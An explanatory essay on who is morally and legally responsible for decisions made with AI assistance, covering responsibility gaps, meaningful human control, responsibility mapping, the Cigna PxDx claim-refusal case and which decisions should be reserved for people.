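# Keeping people morally responsible for decisions made with AI: what to automate, who answers, and how to design the work

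## What it takes for a person to be responsible for a machine-assisted decision

Moral responsibility for machine-assisted decisions concerns who must answer, and who deserves blame, when a person and an AI system together make a decision about somebody else. The question arises wherever organisations use software to rank job applicants, read scans, flag suspicious tax returns or sort claims for public money. People usually hold someone responsible for what that person knew about and could control. Much of the argument is about how to assign responsibility when an AI system reduces a person's knowledge and control but that person still signs off on the decision.

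In a hypothetical case, a benefits officer opens a claim for housing support that a model has already scored. Her screen shows the word "refuse" and a confidence figure. Under the agency's rules, refusal is a reserved decision, meaning a person must take it, so the refusal needs her signature. She has forty claims to clear that day, and she signs. Two months later, after the claimant has lost his flat, the agency discovers that the model had counted the wages of another man with the same name.

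The software company that built the model is the provider, the organisation that makes an AI system or puts it on the market. The agency is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work. The claimant is the affected person. The officer is the reviewer, who checks, approves or overrides the system's output, though she may not have reviewed anything. If she had no real chance to reach a different decision, this was nominal review. If she did, and payslips in the file should have changed her mind, the more likely fault is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite evidence that should change the decision. Her signature in the file doesn't show which of these happened.

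### One word for several relations

In 1968, the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used the story of a ship's captain to distinguish several senses of "responsible". The captain was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard. He was also responsible for the loss of the ship, because he got drunk, and doctors thought him sane enough to be responsible for his actions. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, 2021) lists Hart's senses as role, causal, capacity and liability responsibility.

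In the benefits office, causal, moral and legal responsibility can fall on different parties. The officer is causally responsible for the refusal, but so are the clerk who supplied the wage data and the engineer who matched records by name. Causing a harm is not enough for moral responsibility. Lauwaert and Oimann, in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), give the example of a scientist who drops a tube of poison because a fly gets into her eye. They use "morally responsible" to mean that a person is a fit candidate for praise or blame, whether or not anyone actually praises or blames them. Legal responsibility follows its own rules, and some liability regimes would make the agency compensate the claimant even if nobody in it was at fault.

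One more distinction matters a great deal for design. Answerability is being open to a justified demand for one's reasons, whether or not blame follows. Blameworthiness is deserving blame because one did wrong with enough knowledge and control. The claimant can fairly ask the officer why she refused him, and she may have an answer that clears her. The legal philosopher John Gardner took the capacity to give such answers, which he called basic responsibility, to be the deeper matter. In *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility* he held that bearing the consequences of what one did gets its moral importance from there. (The vocabulary is not stable. Some philosophers use "accountability" for being open to blame. Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, uses it for a relationship in which an actor must explain conduct to a forum that can question, judge and impose consequences.)

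Role responsibility is the sense of responsibility that an organisation can shape most directly. For Hart, a person whose office carries duties is responsible for performing them. Those duties define a sphere of responsibility, which is the range of decisions and outcomes that a person or office must look after and answer for. Peter Cane argues in *Role Responsibility* (2016) that in public institutions this responsibility rests on authority and power, not on the physical and mental capacities of whoever holds the post. If he is right, a minister may have to answer for a refusal that no minister read, and having done their best may be no defence.

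Cane's argument counts against assuming that the last person to handle the file is the responsible one. If a manager has told the officer to follow the model except in certain listed cases, the manager holds part of the authority over this claim. David Owens, in *What is the problem with authority*, argues that when a subordinate obeys a binding command, responsibility for complying passes to the superior. Written guidelines can shift responsibility in a similar way. Lina Alrawashdeh, in the student essay *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers* (2023), imagines a nurse who correctly follows hospital rules and places a young woman with chest pain low in the queue. The woman has a heart attack while waiting. If the rules overlooked cases like hers, the fault lies with their author. A model's recommendation is not formally a command, but it may work as one, depending on what happens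 to officers who ignore it.

### Knowledge, control and the coherent sphere

Two conditions for blame recur through the literature. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias writes that the agent must know the particular facts surrounding the action, and must be able to decide freely and choose among a suitable set of alternatives. The officer seems to fall short on both. She did not know whose wages they were. She was formally allowed to override the model, but if an override takes twenty minutes and a supervisor's approval, that option was less available in practice. *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of AI support for human overseers, describes a dilemma in deliberately restricting an overseer's choices to prevent harm. Blocking unsafe options can work, but it also weakens the causal link between the overseer's choices and the outcome, and in extreme cases it leaves the overseer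 as a scapegoat.

Ignorance excuses a person only when it is justified. Lauwaert and Oimann point out that a driver who runs a red light without knowing the rule is still responsible, because drivers are expected to know it. Atay Kozlovski's *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) discusses a harder case from Kevin Baum and colleagues. Herbert, a personnel executive, rejects April, an applicant, because a hiring system recommends it. The system is biased against Black women, but it is accredited, Herbert justifiably trusts it, and he cannot see its reasoning. On this account, Herbert is not to blame, but he also cannot properly answer for the rejection, because he can explain why he followed the system but not why it produced that output. This makes him something like a messenger. The benefits officer is in the same position if her file held only the score. If it also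 held payslips that contradicted the score, she had evidence that Herbert lacked and a duty to look at it.

Together, these elements set a standard for design. A sphere of responsibility is coherent when the same person has the duty, the knowledge, the power to change the outcome and the obligation to answer for it. This is a working definition, not a theory of moral responsibility. Morality does not always require all four, since Cane's ministers answer by virtue of their office for things they never knew about. The definition is useful because it shows which element is missing, and from whom. The officer has the duty and must answer, but it was the engineer who knew that the model matched records by name, and the manager who had the power to demand a second check. Neither the engineer nor the manager will ever hear from the claimant.

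When the elements of responsibility are split among different people, two things can go wrong. The first is a responsibility gap, in which a harm seems to call for someone to be responsible but no one meets the conditions. The second is that people may blame someone who does not deserve it. Madeleine Elish calls a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The first failure can lead to the second, because people who find no legitimate target for their anger may look for a scapegoat. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) concludes that anyone assigning responsibility has to examine how control is spread across boards, suppliers, specialist teams and frontline staff.

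A responsibility gap is easy to confuse with the problem of many hands, the difficulty of holding any one person responsible when many contributed to an outcome. The ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized off Zeebrugge in March 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep with the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the ship was unstable to begin with. Lauwaert and Oimann argue that this was not a responsibility gap, because several people were responsible and the difficulty was finding out who was responsible for what, and how far. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, however, think a complex organisation can leave every individual with a legitimate excuse. The difference may hardly matter to the person harmed, but it matters to a designer, because better records help identify who was responsible only if someone was.

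### Matthias's dilemma about learning machines

Matthias argues that responsibility was fairly simple to divide before machines could learn. The operator was responsible for a machine that ran as its maker had specified, and the maker was responsible for one that did not. The manual in effect transferred control to the operator, because it described what the machine would do. This division no longer works when a machine keeps learning after delivery. In one of his examples, the lift system in an office tower adapts to traffic by trial and error, and one day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so he misses an expensive meeting. The maker could not predict what the system would learn in that building, and could not remove all its errors because learning by trial and error requires making some. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks is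 unrealistic, or live with harms for which it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible.

He considers the obvious remedy, having a human expert verify each output, but dismisses it in a footnote about cancer diagnosis because if every machine could have its own expert, nobody would need the machine. The same objection applies to an officer with forty claims a day. He concedes more in another footnote than in his main argument, allowing that the maker might still be responsible for *selling* adaptive lifts without proper warning of the dangers. Responsibility for putting an unpredictable machine to work differs from responsibility for what it does on a particular occasion, and much of the later criticism relies on this distinction.

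How much of the dilemma applies to the benefits office depends on the model. If the provider trains the model and freezes it before shipping it, the agency can at least measure its error rate before using it. Matthias's answer was that a statistic about most lifts does not guarantee against an error in one. The argument applies more strongly to an AI agent, a system that carries out a task through many actions of its own, because Matthias worried that autonomous software acts where its creator cannot watch or step in. Almost twenty years later, his emphasis had moved from the machines to their owners. He told The Irish Times (2023) that anyone who wants to close the gap has to take on the big technology firms and wealthy people "who can afford to ignore every rule".

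### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that Matthias described one of four responsibility gaps and attributed too much of it to machine learning. Bureaucracies and companies could produce such gaps long before machine learning existed, and systems that never learn can produce them now.

The gap Matthias described is the *culpability gap*, in which people act wrongly but each has a legitimate excuse. A *moral accountability gap* opens when people can no longer explain to one another what they did and why. The paper's example is a doctor who cannot give a patient the reasons for a diagnosis. An officer who can only tell the claimant that the system flagged him has the same problem. The *public accountability gap* concerns officials' duty to explain themselves to a public forum. Opaque models contribute to it, and so does a change in who exercises discretion. Caseworkers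 who met citizens once held that discretion, but much of it has moved to programmers and data analysts, often in private firms, whose choices the public rarely sees. The *active responsibility gap* exists when the people who build, buy or use a system do not see preventing harm as their job, or do see it as their job but lack the skill or motivation to do it. An engineer who thinks only about match rates is an example, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

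The division is useful for judging proposed remedies. A tool that explains the score might help the officer talk sensibly to the claimant, but it would leave the analyst's choices as invisible as before. A no-fault compensation scheme would pay the claimant but could draw attention away from preventing the next case. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call faith in any single fix of this sort "solutionism". They also argue, somewhat against the prevailing view in the field, that explainable models are neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for holding people responsible. A manager who puts a vehicle on public roads knowing that nobody can adequately predict its behaviour is culpable for that decision, however opaque the vehicle is.

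### Tracking, tracing and an objection

One proposal is meaningful human control, which requires that a system respond to the relevant human reasons and that its conduct be traceable to people able to answer for it. "System" here means the software together with the staff, procedures and rules around it. The phrase comes from debates about autonomous weapons. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven developed it into a philosophical theory in 2018, drawing on John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of when a person's action is responsive to reasons and the person's own.

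The theory has two conditions. *Tracking* requires that the whole arrangement, including the people in it, respond to the relevant facts and to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. The software need not do this alone, since a human part of the system can do it. Tracking failed in the benefits office because nothing there could respond to the clearly relevant fact that the wages belonged to another man. *Tracing* requires that at least one person involved in the system's design, development or use understand what it can and cannot do, recognise that they may legitimately have to answer for it, and be able to live up to that role. Appointing someone is not enough to meet this condition. Kozlovski argues that, in the case of the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018, naming the safety driver as the responsible party achieves nothing unless the driver's training and the car's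 design make it possible to exercise that responsibility.

The people who get blamed may still not be the ones who deserve it. *In the loop, out of sync* (2026) reports two experiments with 780 participants, who read about a hospital triage system that misclassified a patient, with fatal results. One experiment varied whether the tracking and tracing conditions were met. This modestly changed how responsible participants thought the IT staff and the hospital board were, but made no significant difference to their ratings of the nurse who operated the system. People seem to hold the nearest human responsible whether or not the design gave that person a fair chance, so the benefits officer could be blamed unfairly too. These are judgements about short fictional stories, and they show whom people tend to blame, not who deserves it.

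Kozlovski objects that tracking assumes a system can weigh the relevant reasons and act on the result, when reasons often fail to single out one right action. He borrows the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of a person choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Neither career is better, nor are they equally good, because no common unit measures them, and more data would not help. A designer can assign numerical weights to force an answer, but the precision then comes from the designer rather than the case. Kozlovski examines three proposals for making tracking workable, including a scale that ranks reasons by how closely they bear on a system's behaviour, and finds that none deals with the problem.

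The objection also applies to tracing. If a system recommends giving an organ to patient A and cites A's age, the doctor still cannot say why A should get it rather than B, because other good reasons favoured B. The housing refusal involved no such conflict, since the wages were another man's. But the same agency may have one discretionary hardship grant left and two families with strong claims to it. The objection does apply there, and it suggests that somebody has to decide how to settle such conflicts and be ready to defend the decision as a choice. Kozlovski notes that a system could instead decline to recommend anything in such cases, but worries that it would be of little use if they are common.

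### Whether the gaps are real

A fair number of philosophers deny that AI creates a responsibility gap. Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) does so by treating responsibility as a dynamic and flexible process. John Danaher, who thinks some gaps are worth accepting, sets out Tigard's reasoning in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022). If responsibility for a harm traces back to a human, that person can be held responsible. If it does not, and a machine cannot be a fit subject of blame, then it was a mistake to demand a culprit. This second step is rather hasty, because a man who has lost his flat can be owed an answer even when nobody deserves blame.

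Lauwaert and Oimann instead challenge the control condition, arguing that a person can be responsible for an accident without having control when it happens. If a driver with epilepsy has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist, the driver is still responsible, having known the risk, weighed it and chosen to drive. They apply the same reasoning to a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon and to the owner of a self-driving car. Both can foresee the kind of accident that might happen, though not the particular one, and people who take a risk accept responsibility for it. Lauwaert and Oimann concede that a responsibility gap may remain where the consequences really were unforeseeable. According to *In the loop, out of sync*, Köhler and colleagues hold that the familiar standards of negligence and recklessness already cover the vast majority of supposed gaps.

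The argument is strong against Matthias, but it does not show that the benefits officer is responsible, because she never chose to run the risk. The counterpart of the commander is whoever in the agency decided to use the model on housing claims, and that person may have known very little about how it matched records. Negligence also presupposes a standard of care. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci make this point against Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who compare AI failures to the collapse of a bridge built with all reasonable precautions. People know roughly what reasonable precautions are for bridges, but they still dispute what they are for AI.

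Other philosophers grant something to both camps. Vallor and Vierkant, in *Find the Gap* (2024), observe that people routinely have lapses of knowledge and control, so if such lapses abolished responsibility, nobody would ever have been responsible for anything. But they object that Tigard does not explain what justifies the flexible practices he relies on. Their own justification is that holding people responsible helps make them responsible agents. Trystan Goetze, in *Mind the Gap* (2022), argues that computing professionals must take responsibility for the systems they design even when they are not blameworthy for the harm. On balance, the sceptics seem right that unpredictability alone does not excuse anyone who knowingly ran the risk. However, their case depends on someone having foreseen the kind of harm, having had a real choice about it, and having had some standard of care to meet,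 all of which an organisation can arrange or fail to arrange.

A designer who sides with the sceptics still has most of the work to do. The agency needs a person with the authority to adopt or withdraw the model. Before the first claim goes through, that person must have seen what kinds of error the model makes, including mistaken identity, and accepted them on the record. The agency also needs to decide what a careful officer does with a recommendation and give her the time, documents and power to do it, which is roughly what legal tests of human involvement require. The claimant needs someone who can give him reasons and reopen the file. Finally, the agency needs evidence that the arrangement works. It can get some by seeding the officer's caseload with known errors to see whether she catches them. If she signs most of those as well, the agency learns, without a claimant losing his home,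 that it has given her a duty she cannot carry out.

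## Tracing who knows, who can change the outcome and who must answer

In the benefits office, different people had the duty, the knowledge and the power to change things, and the signature on the refusal showed none of this. Anyone designing or judging such an arrangement therefore has to start by writing down who has each of these. This mostly involves asking people questions, which some of them will not be able to answer.

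### Drawing the map

Tracing starts with one outcome for one person, such as the claimant losing his housing support, and works backwards through every choice that helped produce it. People usually remember the model and the signature but tend to forget the goal someone set for the system, the data it reads, the threshold at which it recommends refusal, what happens if nobody steps in, and each reviewer's caseload. Each of these belongs on its own row because different people usually made each choice, sometimes years apart.

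Each row should record who made the choice, what they knew at the time, what they could have changed and by when, and to whom they must answer. The deadline matters because each person can change the outcome only for a limited time. The engineer could have fixed the name matching at any time before release, and the officer could have changed the decision until she signed it. An appeal panel can correct the refusal, but by then the man may have lost his flat. Whoever is listed under "to whom" should be able to demand reasons and act on them, so "the public" will rarely be a suitable entry.

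The next step is to mark two kinds of cell: those where no one answers for the result, and those where someone answers for it but could not have changed it. In the benefits office, the engineer's row gets the first mark and the officer's row the second. A mark points to a problem with the arrangement and does not prove that anyone behaved badly. "Unknown" is acceptable in a first draft, but if it is still there when the system goes live, the agency has launched the system without knowing who controls it.

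### Actor, sense and occurrence

The entries need to describe responsibility more precisely than everyday talk does. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, use a three-part sentence, "actor A is responsible for occurrence O." The actor is an AI-based system, an individual or an institution. "Is responsible for" has one of four senses adapted from Hart, which are causal, role, legal liability and moral. The occurrence is a decision, action or omission by a person or institution, the machine's equivalent of one of these (marked with an asterisk to avoid confusion), or a consequence.

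Each sense of responsibility has its own test. To be causally responsible, an actor need only be a necessary part of some set of conditions that together were enough to produce the outcome. The claimant lost his support because of the wage record and the matching rule together, and neither alone would have been enough, so the clerk and the engineer both count. Role responsibility covers tasks and duties, and Porter and colleagues ask whether the assignment is clear, suits the context, is achievable with the support available, and avoids conflict with the person's other duties. For an officer with forty claims a day, the assignment is probably not achievable. Legal liability depends on the law in question. Negligence requires a duty of care, a breach, harm that the breach caused, and harm of a kind the duty covers.

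They divide moral responsibility into attributability and accountability. An outcome is *attributable* to an actor who helped cause it, could practically have chosen otherwise and could reasonably have foreseen the result. It is then fair to ask for the actor's reasons, which is close to answerability. The actor is *accountable*, meaning they deserve blame, only if they also fell short of a moral duty or a general standard of care. So having a duty to prevent a harm does not automatically make someone blameworthy for it.

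In their hypothetical example, a remote operator sees that a crewless cargo ship is about to hit another vessel, but the connection drops before the operator can act. The ship switches to autonomous mode. Salt covers its cameras, its software fails to classify the obstacle in time, and several of the other vessel's crew die. The missing control signal is not attributable to the operator, who had no link to send it over. Failing to warn the other crew is a separate omission, which might be attributable to the operator if the operator could have raised an alarm. The owner could have had the cameras maintained and could have foreseen what neglect would do. Asking only who was responsible for "the collision" would miss these separate omissions.

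Porter and colleagues' framework has two limits for a designer. It leaves implicit *to whom* an actor is responsible, so the designer has to add this in the map's last column. It also allows an institution to be named instead of a person when nobody can tell who decided. That is sensible as a first step, but if the finished map names only the company, the affected person has nobody to question.

### Cigna's bulk refusals

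In March 2023 ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, and The Capitol Forum reported how the health insurer Cigna refused certain claims. One patient, Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor, had taken a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay for the test, saying it was not "medically necessary". Its refusal letter carried the signature of a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims.

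The process is called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Cigna recruited Alan Muney, a former paediatrician, in 2010 to help find savings. Having a nurse and then a doctor review a claim before refusing it, as was usual, could cost a few hundred dollars, so paying small bills was cheaper. Muney's team listed the tests and procedures Cigna would accept for particular illnesses. Software flagged claims that did not match the list, and medical directors signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor told the reporters, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

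According to the company documents ProPublica saw, Cigna's doctors refused over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. That adds up to about 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks for one person. A single medical director refused 121,000 claims in January and February, which would take about forty hours at the average pace. Spending five minutes on each of the 300,000 claims would have taken 25,000 hours, or more than seventy doctors working full time for both months, so whoever decided how many doctors to employ had also decided that nobody would read the files.

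These figures do not give an error rate, because they do not include how many refusals were wrong or how many claims the same process approved. Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a member of Congress, cited a reversal rate of about 80% in a letter to Cigna. ProPublica's report on the letter makes clear that this rate was for prior authorisations (requests for approval before treatment), so it cannot be used to estimate how often PxDx refusals were wrong.

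The table fills in the map using ProPublica's account, parts of which Cigna disputes. Capitals mark the problem cells. "No one reported" means ProPublica identified nobody outside the company who could demand reasons for that choice.

| Choice | Who made it | What they knew | What they could change, and by when | To whom they answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal: spend less on claims | Cigna's leadership, which recruited Muney | Reviewing a small claim could cost more than paying it | The aim, at any time | NO ONE REPORTED |
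| Data: claim codes, without the patient's file | Muney's team | No doctor or nurse would read the file | What the process took into account, before launch or at any revision | NO ONE REPORTED |
| Threshold: which tests fit which illnesses | Muney's team, later other Cigna officials | In 2014, that listing one nerve test would mean over 17,800 more refusals a year and save about $2.4 million | The list, at any revision | NO ONE REPORTED |
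| Default: refuse on a mismatch | Muney's team, after the legal department approved | Some executives saw a possible "legal gray zone" | Whether a mismatch led to refusal or a closer look, before launch | State regulators, if they investigated |
| Caseload: tens of thousands of refusals per doctor | Managers whom the account does not name | Each doctor's monthly count | Staffing and pace, every month | NO ONE REPORTED |
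| Signature | A medical director | That the codes did not match, but not the patient's history | One refusal, in the moment before signing | The patient and the managers, WITHOUT REAL POWER |
| Appeal | A second Cigna doctor, then an outside reviewer | The patient's medical record | One bill, months later | The patient |

The people who knew most about the effects of a choice had the least contact with patients. In 2014, the officials deciding whether to add the nerve test had a forecast of the refusals and savings it would produce, along with a warning of "a negative customer experience", and they added it anyway. The medical director, whose name was on the letter, had neither the forecast nor a patient file.

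Appeals might have alerted the people who kept the list to mistakes, but Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal. At that rate, 285,000 of 300,000 refusals would go unchallenged. When Van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned it about seven months after the test. Cigna paid his bill, but that didn't help other patients whose claims were refused because of the same entry on the list.

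Separating the occurrences also helps us judge the medical directors more fairly. A director who never saw van Terheyden's records could hardly have foreseen that this particular refusal was wrong. Signing thousands of medical refusals without opening the files is a different act, and a doctor who does it knows that the review is nominal and can fairly be asked for reasons. How much blame that doctor deserves depends on what would have happened to a director who refused to sign, which ProPublica does not report.

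### Cigna's reply and the lawsuit

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it was "incorrect" that its doctors reject claims without examining them. In a press release, Cigna (2023) said PxDx speeds up payments to clinicians for a small number of relatively low-cost procedures. In a later statement, which appears in Hilton (2025), the company added that PxDx is "not powered by AI or an algorithm" and that the review happens after treatment, so nobody goes without care. It also said that most patients pay nothing extra even after a refusal. In its motion to dismiss the patients' lawsuit, Cigna (2024) argued that the process only checks whether a plan covers a treatment. In its formal answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied the paragraph containing the 300,000 and 1.2-second figures, but admitted using PxDx to determine whether certain services were medically necessary.

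Cigna has a point about AI, because a list that pairs tests with illnesses learns nothing, so Matthias's worry about unpredictable machines does not apply to it. But this makes the case more telling, because the knowledge and the power still ended up with different people even though anyone at Cigna with access could have read the list. Cigna's point about timing affects how serious the harm was, since an unexpected bill is usually less serious than a missed treatment, but it doesn't change who made the decision.

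Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) let part of the case go ahead. The patients' plans required a medical director to determine medical necessity, and Cigna argued that it complied because doctors used its PxDx tool. The judge disagreed, holding that the wording does not allow an algorithm to decide while a doctor merely "pushes the button". At that stage a court takes the complaint's allegations as true, so the ruling did not establish what Cigna's doctors did. The judge also dismissed every claim for unpaid benefits, because the patients had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money. Patients cannot easily contest a process if they cannot tell whether it handled their claim. Three of the six could not challenge PxDx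 because a Cigna medical officer had declared that their claims never went through it, and they had no evidence to the contrary.

By August 2026, two named plaintiffs remained. In their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the parties reported that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. They asked for until March 2027 to argue whether the case can proceed as a class action. An earlier order had set the trial for 30 November 2027.

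### Where maps go wrong

The most common mistake is to trace responsibility only to the person who gives the final signature. Cigna's argument in court depended on this mistake, because it assumed that the doctors who signed were the ones who decided. Critics can make the same mistake by blaming a few medical directors for a policy that others designed. Porter and colleagues give the example of the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg. The safety driver had been negligent and pleaded guilty to endangerment, but she alone carried criminal liability. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, despite its well-documented engineering failures.

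On the map, the people who wrote the PxDx list and chose the default belong in the column for actors, and the flag that the software raised is an occurrence. Porter and colleagues argue that an AI system can have tasks but not duties, and that talk of transferring moral responsibility to one can help people avoid their own. The patients suing Cigna say that the PxDx algorithm denied their claims, which is useful for arguing that no doctor did. That may be true as a causal statement, but on this account it does not make the algorithm answerable for the denials.

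The people who set targets are the easiest to leave out, because they never handle a case. Cigna's medical directors received a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared their PxDx cases. A good way to find the people who set targets is to ask reviewers who would notice if they worked more slowly, and what that person would do about it. At Cigna, that would presumably be whoever read the scorecards, but ProPublica's account does not name them.

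## Deciding which decisions people must take themselves

Once an organisation has mapped who made each choice, it has to settle which choices a person must make. The benefits agency reserved refusals for people. It could instead have reserved every decision on a claim, or only the choice of the rule and threshold that software would apply to all claims. Canada's immigration department has an arrangement similar to the agency's for students who apply from inside the country to extend their study permits. Immigration News Canada reports that the department's software can pass routine applicants as eligible but can't refuse anyone or recommend a refusal. An officer still checks for security and criminal problems and takes the final decision.

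### Five grounds, and where each goes wrong

Discretion is one common reason to reserve a decision for a person. When the law leaves an official a real choice, nobody has settled the answer in advance, so someone should choose and be ready to defend the choice. The agency's last hardship grant requires such a choice. But the housing refusal involved no discretion, assuming the law required refusal above a fixed income, so a test of discretion alone would have let software refuse the man because of a stranger's wages. The facts of a case can be difficult even when the law is simple. The test can also mislead when the law is vague. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026), in *Germany*, discuss decisions that depend on a "prevailing public interest". Officials have no discretion in these decisions, because a court can review the answer in full, but scholars they cite think an algorithm couldn't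 apply the phrase.

Irreversibility is an unreliable test for reserving decisions for people, though many people would also use it. A shock from an implanted defibrillator can't be undone, but the device must decide within seconds whether to give one, and a patient who had to wait for a doctor's approval would die. Cigna could have reversed any one of its small refusals, so the test would have reserved none of the PxDx decisions for people. It also matters who judges what is reversible. The agency may consider its decision reversed once it restores the claimant's housing support, even though he has still lost his flat.

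The argument for reserving decisions about force and punishment for people is that a state should have to injure or condemn someone through a person who could have refused. Few people would apply this to speeding fines, where a camera measures one fact and the driver can dispute it. It is also hard to apply to a warship's defensive gun, which has to fire at incoming missiles faster than the crew can deliberate. Nor does the argument cover the housing claimant, who suffered neither force nor punishment.

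In *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), Christine Susienka starts from duties that already exist between people. A doctor owes care to a particular patient and a judge owes justice to a particular defendant, so handing the decision to software leaves a duty unperformed even if the software gets the answer right. In *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (2026), Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues make a related argument about medicine. Following the bioethicist Edmund Pellegrino, they divide clinical judgement into what can be wrong with a patient, what can be done, and what should be done. They argue that AI can help with the options, but that choosing among them takes someone who has publicly committed to the patient's good. The difficulty is that people with no prior relationship to the decision-maker often need protection most, such as job applicants and asylum seekers, who are usually strangers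 to the employers and officials deciding their cases.

Susienka bases her main claim on respect for persons as well as on roles. Respect, she argues, requires someone to *bear the moral weight* of a life-changing decision about a person. That means endorsing the decision as one's own, aware of what it will do to that person's life. A judge who reads out a sentence that software chose has only reported it, and more accurate software would not change that. She thinks the deciders lose something too, because having to apply a law to the person in front of them may lead them to doubt the law. At Cigna, for example, the people who kept its list never had to explain a refusal to a patient.

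But some people would rather not face an official. If a state pays fixed sums to victims of sexual assault who already hold a court judgment, a victim may well prefer a form and an automatic payment to having one more stranger judge her story. Reserving a decision for people also doesn't guarantee that anyone will feel its moral seriousness. Susienka herself doubts that reviewers under pressure to conform would often override a machine, and she leaves the choice of which decisions to reserve to public deliberation.

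These grounds are more useful as prompts than as a test. Reserving a decision for a person makes most sense when a mistake would be hard to repair and the person could notice or weigh something the software can't. If the person could add nothing, reserving the decision mainly provides somebody to blame.

### Danaher's case for accepting some gaps

The discussion so far assumes that somebody ought to carry the decision, but in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher argues that sometimes nobody should. He has in mind tragic choices, which are conflicts between obligations that no decision can reconcile. A doctor who has time to save only one of two patients owes care to both, so she fails one whatever she does, and she may regret it for years even if she chose well. Danaher borrows a comparison from the philosopher Bernard Williams. Someone who learns that their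 wedding fell on a Saturday stops believing it was a Friday, whereas someone who gives up a summer in New York for a beach holiday may still want New York. Williams thought moral conflicts were like the choice of holiday, because the unmet obligation remains.

According to Danaher, people cope with tragic choices in three ways: they deny that the choice was tragic, pass it to someone else, or accept responsibility and live with it. Denial rests on a falsehood. Accepting responsibility exposes people to punishment for a choice that had no right answer. Passing the choice to another person only moves the distress, as it does for the content moderators who look at traumatic posts so that other Facebook users don't have to. Machines, as far as anyone can tell, don't suffer, so delegating to one can remove the burden entirely. But this works only if people then accept a responsibility gap and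 don't hold the doctor responsible for the outcome.

His conditions are that the choice must really be tragic, and that the system must be reliable and engage with the competing moral claims. He also grants that people who delegate too often may lose the ability to make moral choices at all.

A lottery would spare the doctor just as well, and Danaher accepts lotteries when the claims are evenly balanced. He thinks machines do better when the claims are numerous and unequal, as when a health service divides its budget among hospitals. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci raises a more serious objection, that delegating removes no responsibility. On his view, if hospital managers would have to answer for an allocation they made themselves, they should also have to answer for one they had a machine make. Danaher replies that the decision to delegate is a separate act and can be blameless even when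 the outcome is not. Two farmers, for example, can sensibly send a dispute over a field to an arbitrator without being responsible for the verdict. He adds that nobody should have faced blame for the tragic choice anyway. The arbitrator comparison is weaker than it looks, though, because the farmers can usually ask the arbitrator for reasons.

Danaher also considers agency laundering, in which an organisation hides its own part in an outcome behind a machine. To guard against this, he proposes that people openly discuss, before delegating a choice, whether it is tragic and whether the benefits of delegating outweigh the drawbacks. Insurance funds could compensate people for harms nobody expected. Finally, he considers the objection that machines make tragic choices harder to ignore, because designers have to write down trade-offs that human deciders leave vague. He answers that designers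 can build equally vague systems, and that this is sometimes preferable.

That answer relieves the doctor, but the patient's family could no longer find out why they lost. Danaher makes a good case that nobody deserves blame for a tragic choice, but someone can still be answerable for it. The benefits agency could let software rank the two families who want its last hardship grant, and it could protect its staff from punishment for the result. It could still require the manager who set the ranking criteria to explain them to the family that got nothing. This keeps most of the relief Danaher wants. His argument doesn't apply to the housing refusal, because no competing obligation stopped anyone from checking whose wages those were.

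### When the machine makes fewer mistakes

A more direct argument against reserving decisions for people is that they get more of them wrong. Suppose officers wrongly refuse 6% of valid claims and a model would wrongly refuse 4%. For every 10,000 valid claims, keeping the officers means that 200 more households are wrongly refused support. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg et al., 2018) makes a similar comparison for bail decisions in New York City, where judges decide whether to jail defendants before trial. In the paper's simulation, following an algorithm's predictions could have cut crime (mainly failure to return to court) by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Either gain could have been achieved while also reducing racial disparities. *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), by the legal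 scholar Aziz Huq, concludes that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision would be better than a right to a human one.

Defenders of human decisions reply that a model is only accurate at the task someone gave it. Susienka gives the example of a bank whose model is designed to screen out risky borrowers and therefore rejects some people who would have repaid. Those rejections can be unfair even if the model does its task well. The bail simulation is open to a similar doubt, since judges may care about things the algorithm wasn't designed to predict, such as whether a defendant will lose a job. Omeljančiuk and colleagues concede that where evidence shows a tool reduces error, a clinician who declines to use it without justification fails in their professional responsibility, but they hold that even an accurate prediction doesn't settle what to do for a particular patient.

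These replies are convincing for decisions that mix a prediction with a value judgement, but much less so when the question has a checkable answer, such as whose wages are on a record. If a fair test shows that software makes fewer mistakes on such questions, an agency that insists on a human decision is exposing people to more errors for the sake of a principle, and it should be able to explain what they get in return.

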